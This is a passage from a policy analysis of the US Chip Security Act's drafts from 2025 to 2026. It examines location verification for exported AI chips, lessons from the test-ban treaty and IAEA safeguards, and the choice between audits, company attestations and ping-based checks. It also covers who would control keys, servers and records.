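The organisation also wanted to be able to examine the software. Some of the code was open source, and some contractors put theirs in escrow, where the organisation could review it if needed. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the sites were successfully sending signed data. People who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but disliked the effort it took, while those who didn't understand it tended to find the effort excessive.

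The system has lasted. By 2019 the CTBTO's station software was running at more than 100 sites, according to the conference poster *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues. The network had adopted its signature standard in 1999, and by 2018 its 1,024-bit keys no longer gave an adequate safety margin. The secretariat put a staged replacement plan to a working group of member states, and stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine tested the new method. Miljanovic and colleagues don't say whether consultation caused any delay, but a chip maker would normally expect to replace a weak algorithm much faster. In April 2026 the CTBTO still offered operators nominated by their governments a course on generating keys and installing certificates, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

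Governments that distrust one another can share signed data for decades under rules that none of them controls alone, as they do through the test-ban network. Applying the same procedure to AI chips would be harder, because hundreds of thousands of chips can't each have a team of witnesses, as the network's few hundred stations can. Witnesses would instead have to watch the factory's key-making process and test a sample of chips. The network is also a poor model for limited disclosure, because it gives all the data to everyone. That is much easier to accept for earthquake readings than for the locations of data centres.

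Crawford and Chadwick conclude that the signatures created trust only in combination with things the organisation already had, including many sites, several kinds of sensor and staff from many countries.

Nuclear inspectors also use equipment that belongs to the companies they inspect, which is closer to the case of a privately owned AI chip. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes arrangements that can include the IAEA, the site operator, the national regulator and Euratom, which runs the European Union's nuclear inspections. One device, the Enhanced Data Authentication System, splits off the signal as close as possible to the operator's sensor and sends the inspectors an authenticated, byte-for-byte copy without interfering with the operator's work. It has been field-tested at Springfields in Britain.

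The IAEA assumes a very capable opponent for joint equipment. Tolk and Zendel say the assumed opponent knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and can build exact counterfeits of the enclosures. The agency doesn't give partners the trust they want because it would let them alter the equipment or the data. Inspectors must treat every partner as a potential adversary unless the agency's director general orders otherwise.

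### Allies, a neutral body and rivals

Not every government needs all five conditions in full. In the least demanding arrangement, the United States runs the checks and shares the results with an ally, such as one whose customs officers are looking for the same smugglers. A neutral body could instead run the checks for its members, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. In the most demanding arrangement, rivals check each other's chips directly.

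| Condition | Ally receiving results | Neutral body running checks | Rivals checking each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checking | Occasional spot checks may do | The body needs its own servers and evidence about keys | Each side needs both |
| Reciprocity | Useful but not essential | Depends on the bargain among members | Essential |
| Inspectability | The ally can review documents and samples | The body's experts need full access | Each side's experts need full access |
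| Limited disclosure | Mainly protects companies' data | Essential, because the body holds everyone's data | Essential, and hardest to achieve |
| Change only by agreement | Notice and consultation may do | Members set the rules for changes | Each side needs a veto |

An ally can accept less assurance because it has other ways to find out whether it is being misled, and because a wrong result would usually do it less harm. But it still has companies to protect, and a Japanese or Dutch data centre operator might not want an American agency or supplier to know how its stock of chips is changing.

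If a neutral body did the inspections, members would have to trust that body instead of one another's inspectors. The inspections wouldn't have to apply equally to every member. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, doesn't require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept the IAEA inspections that other members must accept. In return, those other members were promised benefits that included help with civilian nuclear power and talks on disarmament. A chip agreement that checked only importing countries would need a comparable offer, the obvious one being easier access to chips.

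O'Gara and colleagues think location checks could help governments cooperate to keep advanced chips away from terrorist groups and rogue states. Most governments share that aim, which makes it a promising purpose for an arrangement among allies or under a neutral body. Their wider goal is a set of rules agreed by democratic nations, which leaves open how a rival such as China would take part.

### Does location say enough about what a chip does?

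A chip can stay where its licence requires and still be used to train a model that an agreement forbids. Avellar and Grunewald treat where a chip is, who uses it and what it is used for as separate questions with separate methods, and Baker and colleagues describe a "large leap" from locating a data centre to determining how it is used. Location checks could therefore be only one part of an AI agreement.

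Baker and colleagues show where that part would fit. They divide the job of verifying rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips running for months, into four tasks:

1. Confirm that models and their outputs came about in the way the developer claims.
2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties.
3. Account for all the computing done in known data centres.
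4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Location checks would help mainly with the fourth task, by showing whether registered chips were still at declared sites. If a large group of chips stopped responding, that would be a reason to look for them elsewhere. The checks could also help with the third task by confirming how many chips a site has. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, so a site with 10,000 of them and no other chips can do at most about 8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. An order that President Trump has since revoked required American developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The site could not have reached that total in 90 days, whatever its chips were doing.

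The calculation fails if there are unregistered chips at the site or anywhere else, such as smuggled chips, older ones without the mechanism or chips from a manufacturer outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that a country intent on cheating would choose the task least likely to get it caught, so good coverage of registered chips would push it towards unregistered ones. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, and it later began to look at a much broader range of information about each country.

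More ambitious hardware could also verify claims about how a chip is used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor to an AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to do this without exposing private data. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that this could make oversight more transparent and more multilateral. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would be open source, which would make it easier to inspect. It would also be updateable, so the parties would have to agree on who could approve an update. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies in this field have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

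### Would a rival ever trust American-designed chips?

A rival government could reduce how much it had to take on trust by measuring distance with its own landmark servers and sending witnesses to the factory, which would give it some confidence in the keys. It could also ask for equipment outside the chip. Two of the six kinds of verification that Baker and colleagues describe use such equipment: network taps, vetted by both sides, that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use, for example. Some of these devices could be fitted to existing chips.

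These replies address false results better than hidden functions. Baker and colleagues say that untrusted suppliers pose a severe security challenge for anything built into the chip, and that insecure chips may need replacing. A government that lets its companies use American chips already runs some of that risk, but a location check adds a regular, authorised message to the outside, which is a reasonable worry. For now, a rival could more easily accept audits, or devices it had helped build, than a closed mechanism inside the chip.

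### Can a tool of export control later serve an agreement?

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that could later support broader AI agreements. They add that chips smuggled now would be hard to trace or recover later, which would make any future agreement harder to verify. The technical exchange would hardly need to change, because the chip would sign the same kind of challenge and the verifier would apply a different rule to the result. For export control, the verifier checks whether a chip might have entered a forbidden country, while under an agreement it might check whether a chip in that country was still near its declared site.

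A second government would find it hard to rely on a tool it had known as a weapon against it, and Beijing already describes the chip bills in those terms. Arms control offers some encouragement. The test-ban treaty, as published by the CTBTO, lets a state base a request for an inspection partly on information from its own "national technical means", a term that covers spy satellites and other national monitoring systems. States agreed to this even though they had long used such systems against one another. But unlike a satellite, a location check depends on a machine inside the other country, which that country can disconnect or decline to buy.

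Years of use for export control would give a suspicious government time to study the system's weaknesses and develop its own chips. An agreement between governments could reuse the experience, server sites and tested firmware more easily than an arrangement in which one country's officials and companies control everything. Tolk and Zendel report that adding authentication to finished designs has proved expensive and may be impossible, and they advise involving the inspectors as early as possible. For AI chips, that would mean leaving room in the design for a second party's key before the chips go on sale.

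## What kind of mechanism do the bills require, and for which chips?

Every version of the Chip Security Act would make the Secretary of Commerce require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, but none prescribes a technology. Transformer noted this about the May 2025 bills. The June 2026 amendment gives examples but still leaves the choice to the Secretary. How demanding the mandate is therefore depends on the sentence that imposes it and on the definitions of a mechanism and a covered chip. The drafters rewrote all three between May 2025 and June 2026.

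### The operative sentence

In May 2025, the Senate and House bills used the same sentence to give the Secretary 180 days from enactment to require any covered chip "to be outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before its export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Neither bill defined location verification.

The wording first changed in July 2025, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). An ANS, or amendment in the nature of a substitute, replaces the whole text of a bill. The file runs old and new words together, as in "outfitted withbe secured by", but the clean August 2025 amendment confirms which words the drafters kept.

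| Text | What the chip needs | What the mechanism does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bills | To be "outfitted with" mechanisms | They "implement location verification" | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | To be "secured by" mechanisms | They "implement location verification" | One year |
| August 2025 amendment | To be "secured by" a mechanism | It "permits location verification" | One year |
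| June 2026 amendment | To be "secured by" a mechanism | It enables "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern" | One year |

"Outfitted with" suggests something in the chip or attached to it. A yearly visit by an inspector doesn't fit that description, but it might help to secure the chip. The July drafters changed the verb in the same document that first listed on-site audits as an acceptable mechanism, so the two edits probably had the same purpose.

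The August change from "implement" to "permits" weakened the requirement further, because a mechanism can permit location verification without carrying it out. Under a literal reading of the August wording, a chip that could answer a challenge would comply even if nobody ever sent one. "Enables", in the June 2026 amendment, has the same weakness, though "reliable" sets a standard that the earlier texts lacked.

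The June amendment also drops the word "before". All the 2025 texts required a mechanism before chips could ship. This was a poor fit for audits, because an auditor can't visit chips at their destination until they arrive. Under the amendment, the Secretary could still require a mechanism before shipment but would no longer have to.

All the texts limit the Secretary to what is "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. That date is an odd choice because the rule could follow up to a year later. If the president signed the Act in December 2026, a method that first worked in summer 2027 would not count towards the first requirement, even though the rule might not take effect until that December. This favours audits and software for existing chips over anything that still needs development.

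The phrase also gives the industry, which has questioned whether tracking is feasible, room to argue. But Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had assured him in private technical talks that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), a Spanish-language article based on the magazine's reporting. The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Foster has an interest in telling the story because he is a co-sponsor, but Nvidia's later conduct is consistent with his account. Its Fleet Intelligence tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by the company's own count, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

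Even a Secretary who accepted the industry's view of pings would struggle to call audits infeasible, because inspectors already carry them out. Each additional acceptable method makes it harder to argue that the Secretary can't require anything.

The June 2026 amendment adds one more limit. The requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Secretary sends to Congress. The timetable is tight:

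1. On the day of enactment, the Secretary starts to assess possible mechanisms and their costs.
2. By day 210, the Secretary reports to Congress and identifies the mechanisms that Commerce plans to propose.
3. By day 270, the Secretary publishes proposed regulations.
4. By the end of the first year, the Secretary issues the final rule.

The recommended mechanisms must detect diversion effectively, be feasible and cost-effective, and ensure American technology leadership. A Secretary who thought that only audits met those criteria could recommend audits alone, and the mandate would then require only audits. The Secretary must consult companies in the supply chain, technical experts, universities and other research organisations, and could also consult foreign governments but would not have to.

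### "Where is it?" and "is it somewhere forbidden?"

The biggest substantive change is in what the mechanism must establish. The May 2025 bills concerned a chip's location in general. They also required a licence holder to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, or with a different user. The August 2025 amendment kept that duty.

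The June amendment narrows the general question to whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or any other country the Secretary adds.

Suppose an owner moves 1,000 chips from Kuala Lumpur, where their licence requires them to be, to Jakarta. Under the 2025 texts, the chips are in the wrong place, and an exporter who learns of the move must tell BIS. The chips would pass the June test unless the Secretary had added Indonesia to the list. The move might still break the licence terms, and BIS could punish it, but the mechanism would not need to reveal it.

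The narrower June question suits timing checks, which can rule out China more easily than they can locate a chip. A verifier who learns only that a chip is "not in China" also learns little about where a company keeps its chips. But the move to Jakarta could be the first leg of a smuggling route. A verifier asking the 2025 question might detect the chips there, while one asking the June question would be warned only once they had reached China or stopped answering.

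Neither question fully addresses who is using a chip. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). His statement concerns who uses the chips, and a chip's location is only a rough guide to its user.

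The difference matters most for chips that the United States has licensed for sale to China. A location check can confirm that such a chip is in China, but not whether the buyer has passed it to a military laboratory in the same city. It's unclear whether this transfer would count as diversion "to" a destination of concern, because the chip was already there. The 2025 reporting duty would have covered it as diversion to a different user, if the exporter found out.

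Rivals also couldn't use a test based on forbidden countries reciprocally, because each would be on the other's list. Every chip either had sold to the other would fail or need an exception. Rivals would have to check whether a chip was still at its declared site, which is closer to the test in the 2025 texts. Allies that shared a list of forbidden destinations could use the June test, which would reveal less about their companies.

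The June version could be stricter in one respect, because the final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern. The 2025 duty depended on credible information that something was wrong, and a chip that merely stops responding doesn't provide that. Under the June wording, a failure to respond could itself lead to a report, after a "reasonable time", set by the Secretary, to check or repair the mechanism.

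### Audits, company statements and pings

The July 2025 draft introduced a list of acceptable mechanisms that has survived in much the same form. CBO describes the options in the committee's March 2026 text as "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". The June 2026 amendment lists:

1. periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
2. periodic attestations, mainly by American companies, that all the chips are accounted for;
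3. "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
4. other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern.

An "or" joins the items, so any one of them can be enough unless the Secretary asks for more. Some descriptions of the bill leave out this choice. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard, describes a duty on chipmakers to track the location of their processors. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, as saying that every chip leaving the country should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The article itself describes "a location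 tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the June list better and suggests that the negotiators kept an alternative to pings in the final package.

The amendment does not specify who carries out the audits or how often. "Periodic" could mean every month or every two years. If an auditor came once a year, an owner could ship the chips away the day after a visit and have almost 12 months before anyone noticed.

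The attestations in the second item are statements by a company about its own stock of chips, unlike remote attestation, which the chips themselves perform. The 2025 drafts called these statements certifications. Under the June text, the company can be one headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or any other entity that the Secretary considers reliable.

The company must also satisfy the Secretary that it has continuous and sufficiently secure control over the chips and their operation. The June amendment sensibly extends this requirement to repair and disposal, since chips removed from their racks as faulty are easy to lose. One study of Nvidia GPUs found a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would remove about 450 a year.

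These conditions suit the big American cloud companies, which run their own data centres abroad, but not a manufacturer that sells its chips outright and has no control over them afterwards. The June text added other reliable entities to those who may make the statement, but the condition about secure control still mentions only American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. On a literal reading, a Japanese operator that the Secretary considered reliable could vouch for its chips without meeting that condition. The Secretary could close this gap in the final rule.

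If companies met the mandate through these statements alone, other governments would have nothing technical to check. For example, an American cloud company might tell the Commerce Department every quarter that all 20,000 of its chips in the Malaysian state of Johor are accounted for. Malaysia could send its own inspectors to the building. But if Japan wanted to know whether some of the chips had gone on to China, it would have only the company's statements, and only if Commerce chose to share them.

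A ping provides better evidence, because Japan could check the chip's signature against the manufacturer's public key. If it had access to the chip and its own server, it could also repeat the timing measurement. The evidence from an audit is somewhere in between, because a second government could ask to send someone along or to choose some of the serial numbers to check.

But a ping also gives a suspicious government more to inspect. A company's statement adds nothing to the chip, so it can't hide an unwanted function, and any inspector can understand a count of serial numbers. The June amendment requires the software or firmware for pings to be "secure" but doesn't require anyone to publish it or show it to the host government. It also doesn't specify who has to trust the "trusted" landmark server, which matters a lot when more than one government wants to use the result.

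Pings may well be the cheapest of the three named options, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026. MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade, according to Infobae. If both assessments are right, the Secretary has a good case for requiring pings widely. A large cloud company might still prefer to make statements, because it already keeps an inventory and would not have to open its firewalls to an outside server.

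### Different checks for different buyers

A clause in the June 2026 amendment allows the Secretary to require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party". The Secretary may base the differences on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. None of the 2025 texts had such a clause, though they didn't forbid variation.

Matching the checks to each company's risk makes sense as a way to catch smugglers. The Secretary might accept a quarterly statement from an American cloud company in Japan, require pings from an established local company in Malaysia, and require both pings and surprise audits from a six-month-old Malaysian company. Inspectors would spend their time where the risk was greatest, much as Avellar and Grunewald recommend in their layered approach.

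The clause has both benefits and drawbacks for other governments. It would let the Secretary adapt the checks to a partner's wishes, perhaps by agreeing to joint audits in one country and a locally run server in another. The proposed regulations would also have to explain how the rules can work in countries with privacy laws or data-localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. This requirement is the clearest place in the amendment where another country's law can affect the design.

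"Foreign policy objectives" is a very broad ground for treating buyers differently. The Secretary could make the checks stricter during a trade dispute and looser after a favourable deal, even if the risk of smuggling hadn't changed. A government that relied on the results would want to know which mechanism produced each one, since "no diversion found" is much weaker evidence after a company statement than after a ping and an audit. The amendment doesn't require the Secretary to publish which mechanism was used for each country or company.

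### No order to build a kill switch

The May 2025 bills did not bar the Secretary's first requirement from including a mechanism that disables chips. The July draft added a "rule of construction", a sentence on how courts and officials should read a law. In the June 2026 version, nothing in the section may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality. Its examples are a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

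Because the sentence uses the word "direct", it means only that the Act doesn't order the Secretary to demand a kill switch. It doesn't forbid the Secretary from demanding one, which drafters would normally do by writing "the Secretary may not require". The August 2025 wording used "requiring" rather than "directing", which has the same meaning here.

Suppose that in 2028 a Secretary wants every chip bound for a particular country to shut down if someone moves it across a border. The Secretary could try to make this a condition of the export licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's controls. The exporter might have to accept the condition or lose the sale. The exporter could argue that the 2018 Act doesn't allow such a condition, but the Chip Security Act's rule of construction would only weakly support that argument.

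The June amendment strengthens this reading with another item in the same list, on the Secretary's "other enforcement authority" under the 2018 Act or any other law. The item's grammar is clumsy. Taken literally, it means that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to limit that authority, but its evident purpose is to leave existing powers as they are.

A company would also have trouble getting a court to enforce the limit, because the June amendment applies section 1762 of the 2018 Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the general statute on court review of federal agencies. The rule of construction still has political value, since members of Congress could point to it if a Secretary went further than they had intended. It gives modest assurance to a foreign buyer worried that the US government might switch off its data centre.

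Under the same rule in the 2025 drafts, the Act did not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. In June 2026 the wording became "meaningfully undermine", so the rule would no longer cover a mechanism that introduced a small weakness.

In July and August 2025 the drafters wrote that the Act did not mandate a "hardware-based location verification mechanism". A manufacturer could have objected that pings were hardware-based, because the device key that signs each reply sits in the chip's hardware. The June 2026 amendment refers instead to a mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". A check that uses a key already in the chip requires no such changes, so it is clearly permitted under the new wording.

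The change makes it easier to start quickly, since chip makers can add firmware to existing designs. However, the Act would not require them to build in new features that a second government might want, such as a separate place in the hardware for that government's own signing key. A manufacturer could add one voluntarily, or the Secretary could look elsewhere for authority to require one.

Foster wants to go much further than the Chip Security Act, under which a diverted chip keeps working while investigators look for it. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

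Requiring chips to have a licence to operate would make smuggling less profitable, because a stolen chip might be useless to its buyer. A foreign data centre would also depend on the licence issuer whenever a chip had to renew or confirm its licence. A rival would be unlikely to accept that from Washington without a share in issuing licences or a veto over their withdrawal. A system that only reports location requires much less trust.

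### Which chips the mandate covers

The bills first define which products they cover by Export Control Classification Number, a code that BIS gives each category of controlled goods. The two main codes in the May 2025 bills are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers and other products that contain them. These bills also cover 3A001.z and 4A003.z, where the z marks products that BIS lists under another heading but that also reach the performance levels of the two main codes.

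The June 2026 amendment keeps 3A090 and 4A090 and adds 5A002.z, a code for products with encryption features, along with related z codes and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". That last phrase is broader than the May bills' wording, which covered similar codes rather than similar items. It would make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the mandate with a product that does the same work but falls under an unlisted code.

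From July 2025, the drafters limited the mandate to data-centre products. The July and August drafts defined these by whether the company marketed them for use in AI data centres. The June amendment refers to products "designed or marketed" for data centres, so a manufacturer could not exempt a data-centre chip by advertising it for something else. The Secretary must also revise the definition routinely to keep other products out. The mandate would generally not cover powerful gaming cards, even though someone could use them for AI work.

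The June text excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. This mostly limits the mandate to GPUs and similar processors, which do most of the computing. The central processor that relays a GPU's replies to a landmark server therefore needs no security mechanism, although a false reading may start there. An agreement that used the mandate's records to estimate a country's computing power would need a separate count of any excluded processors.

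The duty falls on chip designers rather than factories. Since July 2025, the rules of construction have exempted companies that only fabricate chips. Nvidia would therefore have to add a mechanism, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its AI chips, would not. This is a slight drawback for inspectability, because outside witnesses might need access to the factory, and the Act gives the factory no role in the system.

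The mandate's operative sentence applies to any foreign country, including close allies and places to which an exporter can ship without a licence. A chip already abroad when the rule takes effect is covered only if its owner re-exports it or transfers it to someone else. This avoids a costly retrofit but leaves a large stock of chips unchecked, which would make any later count of each country's chips less reliable.

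The duty in the 2025 texts arose only from an export or a movement abroad, so the texts did not need to mention chips inside the United States, and they didn't. The June amendment states this limit explicitly in its rules of construction. As with the kill switch, the wording concerns what the Act directs, but in this case the operative sentence gives the Secretary no domestic power either. The government would need another legal basis to make American data centres take part in reciprocal checks.

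Verifying the location of chips inside the US might be harder legally than technically. Nvidia sells many of the same chips in the US and abroad, and it would probably be simpler to give them all the same firmware. Chips in Virginia might then be able to respond to a landmark server as chips in Malaysia would, but no law would require their owners to allow it.

### Foreign competitors and the waiver

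American companies worry that customers will buy foreign chips that have no location checks. The July 2025 draft responded by authorising the Secretary to issue a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or equipment. The August 2025 amendment made it clearer that the rule targeted foreign chips. The Secretary could issue it to prevent diversion, protect American competitiveness or achieve the Act's other goals.

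If the rule worked, a data centre in Indonesia could not avoid the checks just by choosing a foreign supplier. But the rule would work best on companies that still relied on American tools and wanted to obey American law. A Chinese manufacturer already under US restrictions would have little reason to cooperate. The clause would also have extended US checks to other countries' chips without offering those countries any checks on chips in America.

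The June 2026 amendment contains no such clause, but the Secretary could still issue these rules using the existing power under the 2018 Act. The amendment keeps the power to waive the mandate and a yearly assessment of how foreign chips compare with American ones.

In the July and August drafts, the Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements after issuing a foreign direct product rule, if that rule had failed to deal with the problem of foreign chips. Congress would get seven days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The June amendment raises the notice period to 30 days and sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

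1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
2. Implementing them is inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. The Secretary's powers under the 2018 Act have not dealt adequately with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the mandate.

The Secretary must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy but doesn't need their consent. For the third condition, the Secretary would in practice judge when efforts to use the powers in the 2018 Act had failed, although the amendment's reference to exercising "any and all" of them sounds like a demand to try everything first. Congress could object during the 30 days, but the amendment gives it no special vote to stop the waiver and sets no expiry date for a waiver.

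The more AI chips Chinese companies sell abroad without location checks, the stronger the case for releasing Nvidia and AMD from the mandate. China could therefore weaken the American system by exporting more of its own chips.

It also creates a risk for any other government that relies on the pings. If Japan had arranged to rely on American pings, the Secretary could end the requirement behind them with a month's notice to Congress and no formal notice to Japan. The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires a state to give the other parties six months' notice before withdrawing.

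## Who would hold the keys, run the servers and keep the records?

A government that relied on American location checks would want to know who controls them, but S. 1705, the August 2025 amendment and the June 2026 amendment leave that open. None of the three mentions cryptographic keys, so they contain no rule on who may hold them or who must protect them. They also don't appoint a verifier.

Both amendments come closest to specifying who would run the servers when they list a "trusted" landmark server among the acceptable mechanisms. Elsewhere in the June list, the Secretary decides which other entities are reliable enough to make attestations and whether an unlisted mechanism is acceptable, but the item on pings doesn't specify who decides whether a server is trusted. Because the Secretary writes the rule, "trusted" would probably mean trusted by the Secretary. The server could then belong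 to Nvidia, BIS, a commercial cloud company or even a foreign ministry.

The final bill could specify who holds the keys, but it probably doesn't, because such a clause would go beyond the "minimal changes" that Eastland's sources described. Only the published text can confirm this.

### Four kinds of control

The "key" to a chip's location could mean any of four things, and each would let its holder cheat in a different way.

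| What the holder controls | How to forge a pass | How to forge a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one device key | Answer for that chip from a permitted place | Answer for it from a place where it shouldn't be |
| The manufacturer root key | Certify software imitations as genuine chips | Withdraw the certificates of genuine chips |
| The key that signs firmware updates | Issue an update that gives another machine the use of the device key | Issue an update that delays or stops replies |
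| The verifier | Record a slow reply as a fast one | Record a fast reply as a slow one |

If a chip creates its own secret key, the key can stay inside the chip, and nobody should need a copy. But in the outline by Avellar and Grunewald, the manufacturer provides each chip with its key, so it could keep copies. Anyone with a copy could incriminate an honest owner. For example, they could use the key of a chip licensed for Kuala Lumpur to answer a server in Hanoi within 2 ms. The chip would then appear to be within 300 km of Hanoi, although Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km away.

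To guard against imitations certified with the root key, an importing country's customs officers could switch on each chip, or a sample, have it sign a challenge, and record the public key that verifies the signature. The holder of the root key could not then replace a registered chip with an imitation that used a different key. Withdrawn certificates are harder to deal with, because if the importing government kept accepting the keys it had recorded, it would also accept any that thieves had really stolen.

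A chip accepts firmware updates signed with the firmware-signing key. How much the key's holder could do depends on the chip's design, since some chips keep their most sensitive secrets where firmware can't reach them. The chip's owner also normally has to install the update, so a false one would have to look like a routine fix. Attestation should reveal unexpected firmware, because the chip reports what it is running and the verifier compares that report with reference values. But Nvidia generates those values with each firmware build, so a company that wanted to hide a change could publish values to match it.

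The verifier's operator can falsify a result without any secret key. The chip's signature proves that it answered a particular random number, but not how quickly. In the earlier example of a chip in Kuala Lumpur answering a server in Singapore, 12 ms was quick enough to rule out Shenzhen. If the operator changed the log to 18 ms, the strict limit would grow to 2,700 km, and the chip could again be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. The chip would fail the check, and its owner couldn't use the signed reply to prove that it had arrived on time.

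A second government that received copies of the replies would have the same problem. It could tell if the verifier had invented a pass for a chip that never answered, because there would be no valid signature, but it would need its own clock to tell if the verifier had reported a false time.

### The record of where each chip is

The texts are more specific about the Secretary's powers. In carrying out the Act, the Secretary may:

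1. verify an exported chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate";
2. keep a record of covered chips, including the location and current end-user of each;
3. require certain people to supply the information needed for that record.

This wording has hardly changed since May 2025, apart from the list of people who must supply information. The power to verify is broad enough to allow almost any arrangement. BIS could run its own servers, hire a contractor, accept the manufacturer's results or send someone to check in person. All three powers are optional, so the Secretary could also use none of them.

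The record would be broader than the June 2026 mandate, because it would show where every chip is and who has it. The mechanism would not have to reveal a move from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta, for example, but the record would be wrong until someone reported the move. BIS would therefore depend on companies for much of the information.

It would also be a new kind of record for BIS, which already has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald note that these show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners, partly so that officials can compare reports from different companies. They warn that covering chips re-exported from third countries might need more cooperation than some foreign governments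 would give.

At least one drafter was unsure what the record was for. The August 2025 amendment still contains a note in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Just before the note, the drafter had suggested recording each export or transfer, or each licence or application. A record of chips' locations would be quite different, because BIS would have to keep updating it for as long as the chips existed, whereas it could complete a record of an export on the day of shipment.

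The June 2026 amendment drops the question and returns to "the record", meaning the record of locations and current end-users. It still doesn't define "location", which could mean a country, a street address or a position in a rack. It also sets no schedule for updates. A second government could do much more with a list of buildings updated every week than with a list of countries that BIS had last updated a year ago.

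The June text greatly widens the group who must supply the data. In 2025, the Secretary could demand it only from people with a licence or other authorisation to export or transfer the chips. Under the June text, the Secretary could ask anyone involved in a chip's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer".

The reason is the way Nvidia's chips reach their users. Avellar and Grunewald write that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others from server makers such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few large distributors and many small resellers. A licence holder may not know who ends up with the chips. The June wording would let BIS ask the reseller, and even the firm that guards the data centre. It could also cover TSMC, because the exemption for companies that only fabricate chips applies to the duty to use security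 mechanisms, not to requests for information.

Refusing to answer a request would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, but a small foreign reseller might ignore the request anyway. Avellar and Grunewald think that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, since investigators would need company records and perhaps access to buildings. A government that helped could reasonably ask to see the record in return, which the June amendment neither offers nor forbids.

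The June text comes closest to mentioning cryptographic keys when it gives "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" as an example of what BIS may demand. BIS could plausibly use this to obtain a list of chips' public keys or an explanation of how the firmware signs replies. Demanding the manufacturer's secret root key would stretch that wording, because BIS doesn't need to issue certificates to record where chips are.

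### Reports of diversion and tampering

Under the 2025 texts, the licence holder would have to report chips that were in the wrong place, with the wrong user or "subjected to tampering", even if the attempt to tamper failed. The Senate bill mentions efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent the mechanisms, and the August text adds efforts to falsify them. The duty to report would therefore apply if an owner put a false location into the software, even if nobody had moved the chip.

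The June amendment keeps the tampering language but no longer identifies who must report, and the final rule need not include the reporting duty at all. The Secretary must ask the public which people the duty should cover, how they should share information securely and how they should submit their notices.

The choice matters because different people see different signs of diversion. A guard might notice a missing server, and the operator of a landmark server might notice that 500 chips had stopped answering on the same night, while the exporter might notice nothing. If the rule covered only exporters and they never received the ping results, BIS might not learn of a problem that someone else had already detected.

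Existing BIS guidance partly prevents this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters must look into "red flags" and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. A failed location check would probably be a red flag, so a manufacturer that ran the servers and held the data would take on legal risk.

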